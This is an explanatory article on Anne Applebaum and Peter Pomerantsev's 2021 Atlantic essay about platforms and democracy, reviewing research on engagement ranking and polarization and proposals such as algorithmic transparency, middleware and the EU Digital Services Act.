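# Anne Applebaum and Peter Pomerantsev's "How to Put Out Democracy's Dumpster Fire" (2021)

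## The essay, its authors and its argument

*How to Put Out Democracy's Dumpster Fire* is an essay about the internet and democracy by the historian Anne Applebaum and the journalist Peter Pomerantsev. They argue that a handful of companies now set the rules of American public conversation, that they do so to make money, and that the result is ruining the habits self-government depends on. They also argue that citizens can change those rules. *The Atlantic* published the essay online on 8 March 2021 and ran it in the April print issue under the title *The Internet Doesn't Have To Be Awful*.

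Two months earlier, on 6 January, supporters of Donald Trump had stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Millions of Americans still rejected the result, although courts, state electoral officials, elected Republicans and Congress had all upheld it. Applebaum and Pomerantsev see this rejection as a symptom of the disorder they describe. The pandemic, by then a year old, had also moved much of work, school and social life online.

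Applebaum made her name as a historian of Soviet rule. *Gulag* won the Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction in 2004, and she has also written books on Stalin's war on Ukraine and the crushing of Eastern Europe after 1944. Her last book before the essay, *Twilight of Democracy*, was about the present-day appeal of authoritarianism. Pomerantsev left Soviet Ukraine as an infant, after the KGB had arrested his father for distributing anti-Soviet literature. He worked in Moscow television in the 2000s and drew on it for *Nothing Is True and Everything Is Possible* (2014), about a Russian public so used to official lies that it assumes all of reality is scripted. *This Is Not Propaganda* (2019) continued his work on disinformation. The two also work together at Arena, a research programme on propaganda that Pomerantsev ran at the London School of Economics from 2017 to 2020 and now co-directs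 at Johns Hopkins University. The League of Women Voters of Maine's notice for *Rescuing Democracy from the Tech Bros* names Applebaum as co-director.

Applebaum and Pomerantsev had both written about regulating platforms before. In a column summarized by the Benton Institute, an American communications-policy organization, Applebaum wrote that a single appearance in Washington by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was no substitute for permanent accountability to American regulators. Pomerantsev's articles for The American Interest include "How (Not) to Regulate the Internet" and a 2019 piece that compares the corruption of the "marketplace of ideas" with that of the financial markets in 2008.

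### The argument in four steps

1. Democracy is a skill that people acquire by practice. Applebaum and Pomerantsev take this from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, who was travelling through the United States in 1831. France's own revolution had started from similar ideals and had nearly sent his parents to the guillotine, so he wanted to know why the American version worked. He found much of the answer in local habits, and less of it in the Constitution. Americans governed their own townships, and they formed associations, Tocqueville's word for the voluntary groups in which citizens act together. They used them to build inns, hospitals and schools, to distribute books and to send out missionaries. At the head of a new undertaking, he wrote, one would find the government in France, a great lord in England and an association in America.

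2. Americans have lost much of that practice. Most no longer have much experience of township democracy, and some have little of associations either. The political scientist Robert Putnam was already describing this in the 1990s as a decline in "social capital", roughly the ties and trust that people build up by doing things together. Clubs and committees were disappearing, and a sense of community and solidarity with them.

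3. Online life has taken over the vacant ground, and it teaches the opposite habits. People who might once have learned tolerance and compromise on a committee now join "internet mobs", click Like or Share and move on. They seldom meet opponents, and vilify them when they do. A town meeting has rules of procedure. On a platform a recommender system, the software that predicts a user's reactions and chooses what to show, does much of the work of deciding who gets a hearing. The companies design such algorithms to capture attention, harvest data and sell advertising, and in the authors' account this amplifies the angriest and most divisive speakers and drowns out the reasonable ones.

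4. Democracy cannot work on these terms, so the design of the spaces has to change. If one half of a country cannot hear the other, the two cannot share apolitical courts, a professional civil service or a bipartisan foreign policy. They cannot even agree on what they are deciding.

Applebaum and Pomerantsev propose two kinds of remedy. In the first, legislators and regulators would open the platforms' algorithms to public oversight and impose legal obligations on the companies. In the second, citizens, technologists and public bodies would build online spaces for civic purposes, with Taiwan as the model.

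The essay's subtitle refers to an "internet kleptocracy" that profits "from disinformation, polarization, and rage". A kleptocracy, or rule by thieves, is a state whose rulers use their power to enrich themselves, and Applebaum normally applies the word to such states. In The Atlantic that November, Applebaum (2021) described modern autocracies as networks of "kleptocratic financial structures", security services and professional propagandists. Facebook and Google do not run a state or rob a treasury, so the phrase can only be an analogy. A few people rule a space where many others spend their lives, and they take attention and personal data from it, which they turn into advertising revenue. The analogy is strained, since users sign up freely and pay nothing for the service. Applebaum soon chose a better word, calling the internet "oligarchic" or "oligopolistic" in the Council on Foreign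 Relations' *Can Democracy Survive?*, a public conversation of 4 May 2021, and keeping "kleptocracy" for governments like Russia's.

Steps 3 and 4 combine two complaints that need different kinds of support. The first is that platforms make people angrier and more divided. Researchers can measure this effect, and the complaint fails if they find none. The second is that a few companies make the rules of public conversation though nobody elected them, which is why the authors write that Americans feel powerless "because they are". This objection would still apply even if every feed were harmless. Readers who doubt the evidence on polarization can therefore accept much of the case for public oversight, though probably not the claim that democracy is "becoming impossible".

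### What platforms can be blamed for

Putnam published "Bowling Alone", his first well-known article on the decline of clubs and committees, in 1995, nine years before Facebook launched. Social media did not start that decline, which Putnam blamed mostly on television and the passing of an unusually civic generation. Applebaum and Pomerantsev do not dispute the order of events. They write that with the arrival of internet platforms the older problem "has morphed into something altogether different". That claim fits the dates, but the subtitle's stronger claim, that the kleptocracy has killed off "our democratic habits" by itself, does not.

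Under that version, the platforms could still be at fault in several ways. They may have taken more of people's time away from associations that were already shrinking, but this is a claim about how people spend their time, and figures from the 1990s cannot settle it. They may have offered a poor substitute to people who no longer had a lodge, a union branch or a parish to go to. Or they may have changed how people talk about politics, whether or not those people belong to any association. The essay relies mostly on the second and third claims.

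If associations declined for reasons that still apply, making social media feeds calmer will not bring them back. Even with a perfectly fair recommender system, a citizen who has no committee to sit on gets none of the practice that Tocqueville thought essential. The historical half of the argument therefore supports building new civic spaces more than regulating the existing platforms, although regulation may still be worth having for other reasons.

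Applebaum also blames communications because countries with very little in common have produced similar anti-democratic movements. In the May 2021 conversation she listed the United States, the Philippines, Poland, Spain, Venezuela and Brazil, and said that something more universal must be going on, to do with economies "and maybe even our information ecosystems". Watkins reads her unsympathetically in *The Fractured Right*, a New Left Review article, and presents her view as the stronger claim that only a revolution in communication on the scale of Gutenberg's can explain the new right's rise in such different places.

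The comparison is suggestive but too weak to support that conclusion. Applebaum named other causes in the same conversation, including inequality, rapid economic and demographic change, the loss of whole professions and ambitious leaders who refuse to follow the rules. Several of these are as global as the internet, so a list of countries does not show which cause is responsible. Venezuela is also an awkward example, because Hugo Chávez took office there in 1999, before any of the large social platforms existed.

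### How the essay circulated

The essay spread quickly among people who follow media and civic technology. NextDraft's *We Need to Talk*, a newsletter item of 9 March, reproduced the passage on algorithms. The Living Library, an online collection on innovation in governance, posted a long extract from The Atlantic and mistakenly credited it to the essay's illustrator, Yoshi Sodeoka. The Benton Institute listed the essay in its digest, and the Council on Foreign Relations put it on the reading list for its conversation with Applebaum. In Ukraine, the Kyiv Post ran the essay on its opinion pages under Applebaum's name alone. Front Porch Forum, a network of online neighbourhood forums based in Vermont, posted the opening paragraphs on its website. A long French summary praised the article as rich and took its title, "Ré-imaginer l'internet : pour des médias sociaux publics" ("Reimagining the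 internet: for public social media"), from one of the essay's proposals.

Most of these outlets serve readers already interested in the subject. Their reposts are a sign that such readers found the essay worth sharing, but not evidence that it persuaded a legislator or a company.

### How the authors restated and revised the case

In May 2021, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, challenged a central part of the essay's diagnosis. Applebaum had complained that a few wealthy companies control the internet. Haass replied that he would have thought the problem was "just the opposite", because he had grown up with three television networks, whereas now everybody could be a broadcaster and people no longer shared any common experience. Applebaum agreed at once and said fragmentation was why she wanted reform. The two descriptions are compatible, since anyone can publish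 while a few firms decide whose posts spread. But they have different implications for reform, because breaking up the large firms would disperse their power and could also divide the public further. In the same conversation, Applebaum suggested a "public service social media", algorithms that build consensus, and better access to Facebook's algorithms for civil society.

Applebaum repeated the argument, at points almost word for word, in a lecture at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania on 31 January 2023. According to *Applebaum*, the university's report of the evening, she made the complaint about authority most clearly when she said that Tocqueville, visiting cyberspace, would find people who "didn't control the rules of their society", as if he had arrived in America before 1776. She compared the present with the 1890s, when a small class of very rich people answered to nobody but themselves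 and perhaps their shareholders, and recalled that Theodore Roosevelt then broke up the monopolies. She offered Front Porch Forum as an example of something better.

Her account of the false claims about the 2020 election is more complicated than the essay's third step. In her account, Trump and his supporters put the story out, television channels amplified it, and then it spread again online. If so, reforming the platforms alone would not stop politicians and television channels from spreading such claims.

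Pomerantsev later revised more of the argument. In *The Structural Disintegration of the Public Sphere* (March 2025), he revisited the history and conceded that the public sphere "was always somewhat mythologized". Only elite, slave-owning men debated in the Athenian agora, and the coffeehouses of 18th-century Britain, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas idealized, served one segment of society. The same caution applies to Tocqueville's America, where in 1831 some two million people were enslaved and women could not vote.

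Less obviously, the democracy that Pomerantsev thinks has been lost differs from Tocqueville's. Tocqueville's citizens took part in person. The 20th-century system that Pomerantsev describes, with its partisan newspapers and national broadcasters, let millions follow a national debate "without direct interaction", because journalists and parties spoke for them. He grants that it shut many voices out. This democracy relied on representation, so it needed different habits from those of a township. People who want to restore it would presumably start with newspapers and broadcasters, rather than with the neighbourhood, as they would for Tocqueville's version.

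The newer essay keeps both of the 2021 remedies. Pomerantsev asks for "radical transparency" about how platforms work, with access to data for independent researchers, and opposes policing individual posts unless they break existing laws. He also wants online equivalents of town halls and libraries. He adds a proposal for a new kind of journalism. He argues that conspiracy theories do best among people who feel powerless and disconnected, because they offer a false sense of belonging and purpose, and that fact-checking does nothing about that need. He therefore wants journalists to try to restore some sense of agency, for instance by working with lawyers to get a wrong put right after reporting it. The 2021 diagnosis is mostly about the supply of content that algorithms push at people, while this proposal deals with demand. It also comes closer to Tocqueville's question of what gives citizens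 the experience of getting something done. Pomerantsev (2025) returned to the theme that November in *Journalism In An Age Of Authoritarianism*, which calls on the media to rethink their role in protecting democracy.

Applebaum, meanwhile, has focused more on the people who exploit the system. In the CNN analysis *Journalist sounds alarm on dangers of propaganda*, Darcy describes Applebaum's 2024 cover story for The Atlantic as a warning about autocratic forces, including Trump, that wage information wars to discredit liberalism. That summer, she and Pomerantsev made the first series of The Atlantic's podcast *Autocracy in America*.

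In *The Myth of the "Censorship Industrial Complex"*, Applebaum (2026) defends the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms, against her own government. She reports that the United States has banned one of the officials who created the law from entering the country and sanctioned four European researchers who had campaigned for it or against hate speech. She has a personal stake in the dispute, because a State Department official had put her on a list of people whose communications with a government office on foreign propaganda he wanted to see.

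## How engagement ranking works and whether it harms democracy

Applebaum and Pomerantsev claim that algorithms designed to capture attention amplify the angriest and most divisive voices. They also claim, in a line NextDraft quoted, that "radicalization spreads quickly".

That argument has several steps, and each needs its own evidence. Ranking might amplify hostility without changing anyone's mind. It might also make partisans dislike each other more without making them more willing to accept a stolen election. Most of the experiments measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side rather than disagreement over policy. Fewer have tested for radicalization, which means adopting extreme views or condoning violence.

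### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by how likely each post is to draw clicks, comments, shares or viewing time. Platforms did not start out this way. According to Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms*, Facebook's News Feed of 2006 showed friends' posts in order of time, and the company largely dropped that order in 2013, when many people had more updates than they could follow. Twitter changed its default in 2016. The details vary by company and change often, but the basic procedure is this:

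1. The system collects candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and often from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will react in each of several ways. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report. They included retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.
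3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first.
5. The user reacts, or scrolls past, and that behaviour becomes training data for the next round of predictions.

Suppose a company gives a like a weight of 1, an angry reaction 5 and a comment 15. (These weights are invented for the example.) The score of a post is then

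score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(angry reaction) + 15 × P(comment)

Post A reports a sensible compromise on a town budget. Post B accuses the other party of treason.

| | P(like) | P(angry reaction) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 + 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.88 |

Post B scores much higher than post A, although fewer than a third as many people would like it. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants anger. Most of B's score comes from comments, and an insult adds as much to the score as a word of thanks. If the company set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, B would still lead by 0.63 to 0.25. A would overtake B only if the company also cut the value of a comment to less than about 2.3 likes.

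The example assumes that divisive posts draw more reactions. In *Technology and democracy* (2021), published nine months after the Atlantic essay, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev explain why they might. People pay attention mostly to negative news and prefer to share messages in moral and emotional language. Newspapers exploited the same weakness long before the internet. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev think platforms make it worse because the volume of posts forces people to make a stream of tiny decisions, and because the companies measure every click and use it to refine what they show next. They compare the result to junk food by the supermarket till, which satisfies a craving at the expense of health. The comparison holds only if people would choose something else on reflection, which Milli and colleagues set out to check.

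### Whether ranking amplifies hostility

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user to rate them all. This design addresses the objection to older studies that people see angry posts because they follow angry accounts.

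The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies was 0.24 higher, and readers felt worse about the opposing side afterwards, by 0.17.

Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly above the chronological ones overall, but they rated its political choices 0.18 lower. The junk-food comparison therefore fits political tweets but fits other tweets rather poorly. Ranking tweets by what users say they want doesn't simply fix the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because fewer tweets from the other party appeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed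 about the same.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists several other audits with similar findings, in which Twitter's ranked timeline favoured toxic, emotionally charged or low-credibility content. Much of this research is on Twitter, now X, which published its ranking code in 2023, and the findings may not apply to Facebook or TikTok.

The evidence is mixed even on X. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, trained language models to predict a post's success from its text alone, after removing the effects of audience size and timing. On X, people shared posts more when they contained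 insults and attacks on identity, and less when they showed respect and nuance. But posts with more analytical language got more impressions (the number of times X displays a post), so the "angriest voices" are the most shared on X but not obviously the most seen.

Törnberg also compared X with two rivals that rely less on engagement ranking. Neutral, less emotional posts got more reposts on Bluesky, and posts showing reasoning, nuance and compassion did well on Mastodon. Toxic language brought some reward on all three platforms. The comparison suggests that a platform's design and culture matter a good deal, but the platforms have different users, and Törnberg cannot separate the effects of the software from those of the people using it.

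In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with no recommender system to see how much of the problem would remain. They gave 500 software agents, each run by a language model, personas drawn from an American election survey, and let them post, repost and follow one another for 10,000 steps. The agents sorted themselves into partisan camps. A tenth of them collected 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. The more partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

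Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these faults can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic set-up does not quite show this, because half of every feed consisted of strangers' posts that the system picked for their popularity, a crude form of engagement ranking. The version that put those posts in chronological order is a better test. Attention became much more equal (the most-followed agent had 56 followers on average, down from 203), but the agents were as segregated by party as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Promoting empathetic and reasoned posts weakened that link but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

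The result is only suggestive, because language models imitate voters and Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point. Such simulations are still becoming more common, partly because platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses software agents to compare possible changes to a feed before anyone tests them on people.

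### Whether it changes what people think

For a while, the best evidence suggested that engagement ranking did not harm democracy. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. Some users got a chronological feed, some saw no reshared posts, and some saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. The results, published in 2023, showed large changes in what people saw and no detectable change in polarization or other political attitudes.

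In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation, which is that the researchers switched the algorithm off after it had already affected users' opinions. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had previously used the chronological feed. When these people switched to the algorithm, their opinions on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

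The reason seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing even in a chronological feed. This is a good argument against reading too much into the Meta results, but the evidence comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the less common setting. Gauthier and colleagues accept that these people may differ from other users in unmeasured ways.

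Affective polarization did not change in either group. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may need longer than several weeks to shift. But if the result is taken at face value, the danger differs from the one in the essay, because the feed pushed people one way politically without making the two sides hate each other more. X's algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed did. These findings support the worry about a private company setting the rules more than the worry about rage. They do not prove that Elon Musk, who bought the platform in 2022, tilted the feed on purpose, because earlier research found a similar lean to the right under the previous owners.

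Another explanation for the Meta results is that a chronological feed changes everything at once. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile content directly. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. The experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with altered feeds on seven of those days.

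People who saw far fewer of these posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice as large. People who saw more of the posts cooled by 2.48 degrees. These changes are small on a 100-point scale, but Piccardi and colleagues equate them with about three years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility. They measured the effect the day after the experiment ended, and it may have faded later.

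Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the larger and longer test needed to follow up this result. For six months around the 2024 election, their browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people using desktop computers. The analysis covers 9,386 participants, divided between five alternative rankings and a control group. Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party.

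Two of the five rankings individually had a statistically significant effect. One promoted compassionate and reasoned posts while demoting outrage (an effect of 0.042 standard deviations), and the other mixed in news from 95 credible outlets (0.044). The second did not detectably increase people's knowledge of the news, so it is unclear why it worked.

These effects are tiny. Stray and colleagues expect larger ones if a platform changed the feed for everyone, including on phones, because writers and politicians would then adapt to the new ranking. This prediction is plausible but untested. The experiment provides more direct evidence against another of the essay's assumptions, that the companies need rage to make their profits. Under the alternative rankings, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, so the companies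 could still have reasons to object.

Leaving a platform has had mixed results. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. But Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev report that in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed on Facebook thought better of other ethnic groups than those who left it. One guess is that the effect depends on whom people meet offline.

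### The case against blaming the algorithm

When the essay appeared, experts already disputed its claim about radicalization. In April 2021 the sociologist Chris Bail published a book that found "surprisingly little evidence" that algorithms facilitate radicalization. *World Wide Weapon*, a hostile review, argues that the attack on the Capitol had made his finding outdated, since people had used Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to incite and plan it. But people can also plan an attack by telephone, so this shows that the platforms were useful to extremists without showing that a ranking formula made them extremists.

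An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, gives the fullest defence of engagement ranking. It argues that extremism comes from users and politics and that algorithms mostly reveal it. American polarization began to rise decades before Facebook and has risen fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. In countries such as Germany and Norway, where social media use is also high, polarization has risen more slowly or fallen. A study of 1,181 people found that the audience for extremist YouTube channels was small and already high in racial and gender resentment, and that it mostly arrived through subscriptions and external links.

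The YouTube finding is the strongest of these, and it leaves the essay's claim about radicalization with little support. The country comparison is weaker, because it shows only that social media are not enough to polarize a country. The same feed could still do more damage in the United States, with its two hostile parties, than in Norway. Reason's evidence also stops around 2022, before the experiments on X.

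The political scientist Kevin Munger co-wrote some of the research that Reason relies on, but he is much more critical of social media than Reason is. In *"The Algorithm" is the only critique of "The Algorithm"*, Munger (2024) complains that the phrase flatters the companies by implying that they can brainwash their users, which is what they would like advertisers to believe. He says it also suggests an easy remedy, in which regulators make Mark Zuckerberg adjust some code and life goes back to normal. Munger thinks the important technology is "quantified audience feedback", the visible counts of likes, shares and views from which everyone who posts learns what an audience wants.

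If Munger is right, changing the ranking formula would leave most of the problem in place. Larooij and Törnberg hid the counts in their simulation and found little effect, but they were studying who followed whom, while Munger's claim is about what people learn to write.

The best answer to the sceptics starts from the same point, that an experiment changes one person's feed and leaves the rest of society unchanged. Someone who gets a chronological feed for seven weeks still reads posts by people who have spent years learning what the algorithm rewards. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta studies, and Törnberg extends it to politicians, arguing that researchers have concentrated too much on voters. In his view, politicians need attention and can see which posts get it, so those who are good at conflict may gain an advantage over those who are good at compromise, an effect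 that no experiment on individual users could detect.

That is a serious argument, but if no experiment on users can refute the claim, none can confirm it either, so its defenders need some other kind of evidence. Törnberg has measured what platforms reward, though he says this does not show how the rewards have changed politics.

### Whether it damages institutions

There is little research on this last link, and experts disagree about the basic mechanism. Stray and colleagues cite work finding that affective polarization weakens support for democratic norms and makes compromise harder, but they also acknowledge scholars who find limited evidence that it is connected to undemocratic attitudes or political violence. Their own experiment had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, but it reduced polarization so little that this result is weak evidence either way.

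Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev are more cautious here than the Atlantic essay. They write that the internet and social media "erode democracy and they expand democracy", and give evidence for both. Studies have linked social media to ethnic hate crimes and votes for populist parties. But activists have used social media to organize against autocrats, and a comparison of 157 countries associated internet access with less official corruption.

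They also argue that leaders have less to fear from breaking the rules if voters forget quickly. In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, unlawfully suspended Parliament. Google searches on the subject fell by 93% within five days of the Supreme Court's ruling, and Johnson won an election a few months later. The example is weak, because people may stop searching for a subject once they have found out what they wanted to know, and there is no comparable figure for a scandal in the age of newspapers.

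The false claims about the 2020 election are a harder case for the essay because they did threaten an institution. Reason cites a Harvard study of 5 million tweets and 75,000 Facebook posts about fraud in postal voting. The study found an "elite-driven, mass-media led process" in which Trump, the Republican National Committee and major news organizations spread the story, much as Applebaum later described it. The lie did not originate with recommender systems, though they may have helped the kind of politician who tells such lies, as Törnberg's theory would predict. But nobody has yet shown that politicians behave differently when a platform changes what it rewards.

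## Opening and regulating the algorithms

Testing whether politicians behave differently when the rewards change would require changing the ranking across a whole platform, which only its owner can do. Applebaum and Pomerantsev want outsiders to have more power over such systems. They propose algorithmic transparency, which means giving outsiders enough data and access to check what a ranking system does. They also want regulators to examine how posts spread, and discuss letting users choose an independent company to filter what they see.

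### Studying a system that keeps changing

J. Nathan Matias, who studies people and algorithms at Cornell University, points out that a ranking system learns from its users while they adjust to what it shows them, so reading the code once would reveal little about its effects. In the earlier example of the town budget and the treason accusation, a published formula would show that a comment counts for fifteen likes, but not how many people will comment on an accusation of treason or how many politicians will start making such accusations. Matias therefore wants independent researchers to run experiments continually, with users who have agreed to take part.

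Matias's experiment on Reddit's world-news forum shows why researchers need to study people and software together. In 1,104 discussions of articles from unreliable sources, he tested messages that encouraged readers to check the facts. Readers did more checking, and Reddit's algorithm, which nobody had altered, then moved the articles down by as much as 25 places on average.

The browser-extension experiments by Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues come close to what Matias asked for, since they used volunteers and needed no permission from the platforms. But these extensions work on desktop computers, not in phone apps, and they cannot show what the platforms themselves are testing at the same time.

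Since 2021, social media companies have shut off other ways to see inside their platforms. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

### Responsibility without full understanding

Sara Collins (2021), then at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objected to the essay's emphasis on how little anyone understands the algorithms. She made the objection in *To Rein in Big Tech, Focus on Privacy, Antitrust and Real Harms*, published on 15 March 2021, a week after the essay. She agreed that research was important, but thought it more important not to let companies treat their algorithms as if they "fell from the sky". Companies choose the question each algorithm answers and the data it uses, she argued. "These companies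 are their algorithms", she wrote, and the law should hold them responsible for the results.

Collins would start with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can already act against unfair and deceptive business practices. She also wants stricter antitrust enforcement and an expert regulator that could write rules on competition and the use of algorithms. Privacy law would limit how much data companies collect and what they do with it.

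Most of this supplements the essay. Applebaum and Pomerantsev also want legal obligations, and Applebaum later cited Theodore Roosevelt's attack on the monopolies as a precedent. Collins disagrees with them mainly about what to do first, and he has the better argument on deception, because a regulator can compare a company's public statements with its internal documents without understanding every prediction its model makes.

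Unfairness is harder to establish. Under the FTC's governing statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Feeling two degrees colder towards the other party is hardly such an injury, and any damage to democracy falls on everyone, including people who never use the platform. Somebody would have to measure that damage before a court could hold a company responsible for it, so Collins needs the research that Matias proposes.

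### Middleware

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had considered some of the same remedies as Collins and found them inadequate. In April 2021, *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (Fukuyama, 2021) set out the conclusions of a Stanford University working group concerned mainly with the power of a few companies to amplify or silence political voices. Fukuyama gave his reasons more fully at an October event, transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021). He expected a break-up of Facebook to take ten years, after which one of the successor companies would probably take its place, because users benefit from being where other users are. He also thought privacy law might protect the incumbents, which already hold large amounts of data.

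He proposed middleware, independent software that lets users choose who filters and ranks what a platform shows them. The treason accusation might travel like this:

1. Its author posts it on Facebook.
2. Facebook runs its usual checks for pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement. The post passes.
3. Facebook sends the post to the filter that a particular reader has chosen. Suppose a group of universities runs this filter and rates the credibility of sources.
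4. The filter finds no credible source for the accusation. It attaches a warning, moves the post down or hides it, depending on how much control the rules give it.
5. The reader sees the result. A neighbour who has chosen a different filter may see the same post at the top of the feed.

Fukuyama's critics in the Journal of Democracy worried about what would appear in other people's feeds. In three of the four responses, they argued that middleware would not curb the spread of toxic content and might increase it. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan (2021) supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly by neglecting the people who use open forums to manipulate debate and harass marginalized groups into leaving.

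In *The Future of Platform Power*, published in July, Fukuyama (2021) replied that the toxic content was a real threat but that neither governments nor companies could legitimately suppress it. The First Amendment protects false and hateful speech unless it incites violence or crime. He therefore argued that policy should target artificial amplification rather than the speech itself. He was happy that Twitter and Facebook had removed Trump, but he asked those who wanted platforms to protect democracy how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022.

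Fukuyama conceded to the audience in October that somebody would inevitably offer a pro-Trump filter and that middleware would reinforce the existing bubbles. So the dispute depends on which of the essay's two complaints matters more. Middleware would take some power away from unelected companies, but it would do little for citizens who cannot hear one another. People who enjoy political hostility are presumably the least likely to choose a filter that removes it.

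Fukuyama's argument that middleware is politically feasible is weaker. He thought Congress was too divided to regulate content, and hoped that middleware might win broader agreement because it does not obviously favour either side. But his plan also depends on regulation, since Congress would have to make the platforms, some of the richest companies in the country, open their systems and give the middleware companies a share of their advertising revenue.

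By July Fukuyama had concluded that only a lighter version of middleware was politically feasible, one that might add labels but leave the platform's own service largely in place. This gives up much of the original aim, because Facebook could still put the accusation at the top of the feed, and a warning beside it would not undo the amplification. No version of middleware can restore a post that the platform has deleted. Fukuyama came to see this as a serious gap, citing reports that platforms had suppressed pro-Palestinian posts and critics of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi.

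Several practical difficulties remained:

- **Processing.** In 2021 Fukuyama did not know whether small companies could use artificial intelligence to sort so much material. Piccardi and colleagues have since used a language model to re-rank X feeds while people read them, so the technical problem looks much smaller.
- **Cost.** Fukuyama asked why, if people wanted middleware, nobody was already selling it successfully. His answer was that companies lacked a financial incentive, which is why he wanted a share of the platforms' revenue. It is also possible that few people want it enough to pay.
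- **Privacy.** The legal scholar Daphne Keller, his most sympathetic critic, pointed out that Facebook posts often circulate only among friends. A reader who chooses a filter would be handing it the posts of friends who never agreed to that. Posts on Twitter are mostly public, so the problem is smaller there.

Nathalie Maréchal, another of the original critics, was "not convinced" in October that middleware would be one of the more powerful remedies, but she was fairly sure it was worth pursuing.

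Bluesky, a network with mostly public posts, has tested part of the idea. Its users have been able to choose feeds built by other people since 2023 and subscribe to independent labelling services since 2024. This shows that user-chosen ranking can work on a network designed for it, but not that Facebook could be made to offer the same choice or that most people would use it.

### What Europe enacted

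The European Union has gone furthest in turning the essay's ideas into law. In *The Atlantic* (2021), Applebaum and Pomerantsev wrote that European regulators were concentrating on "scale and distribution, not content moderation". Free-speech protection would still cover one person's tweet, but not a million bots posing as people. Applebaum and Pomerantsev noted that platforms already removed bot networks, but that outsiders had hardly any way to check how well they did so.

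The law they had in mind was the Digital Services Act (DSA), then still a proposal. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use every month. As Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarizes the rules, these companies must:

- assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, such as harm to fundamental rights or to "civic discourse and electoral processes";
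- undergo independent audits;
- offer at least one recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user;
- explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The DSA also has rules on reporting and removing illegal content, so the essay's contrast between distribution and content describes only part of the law.

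The feed without profiling may achieve less than expected, since switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on opinions in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

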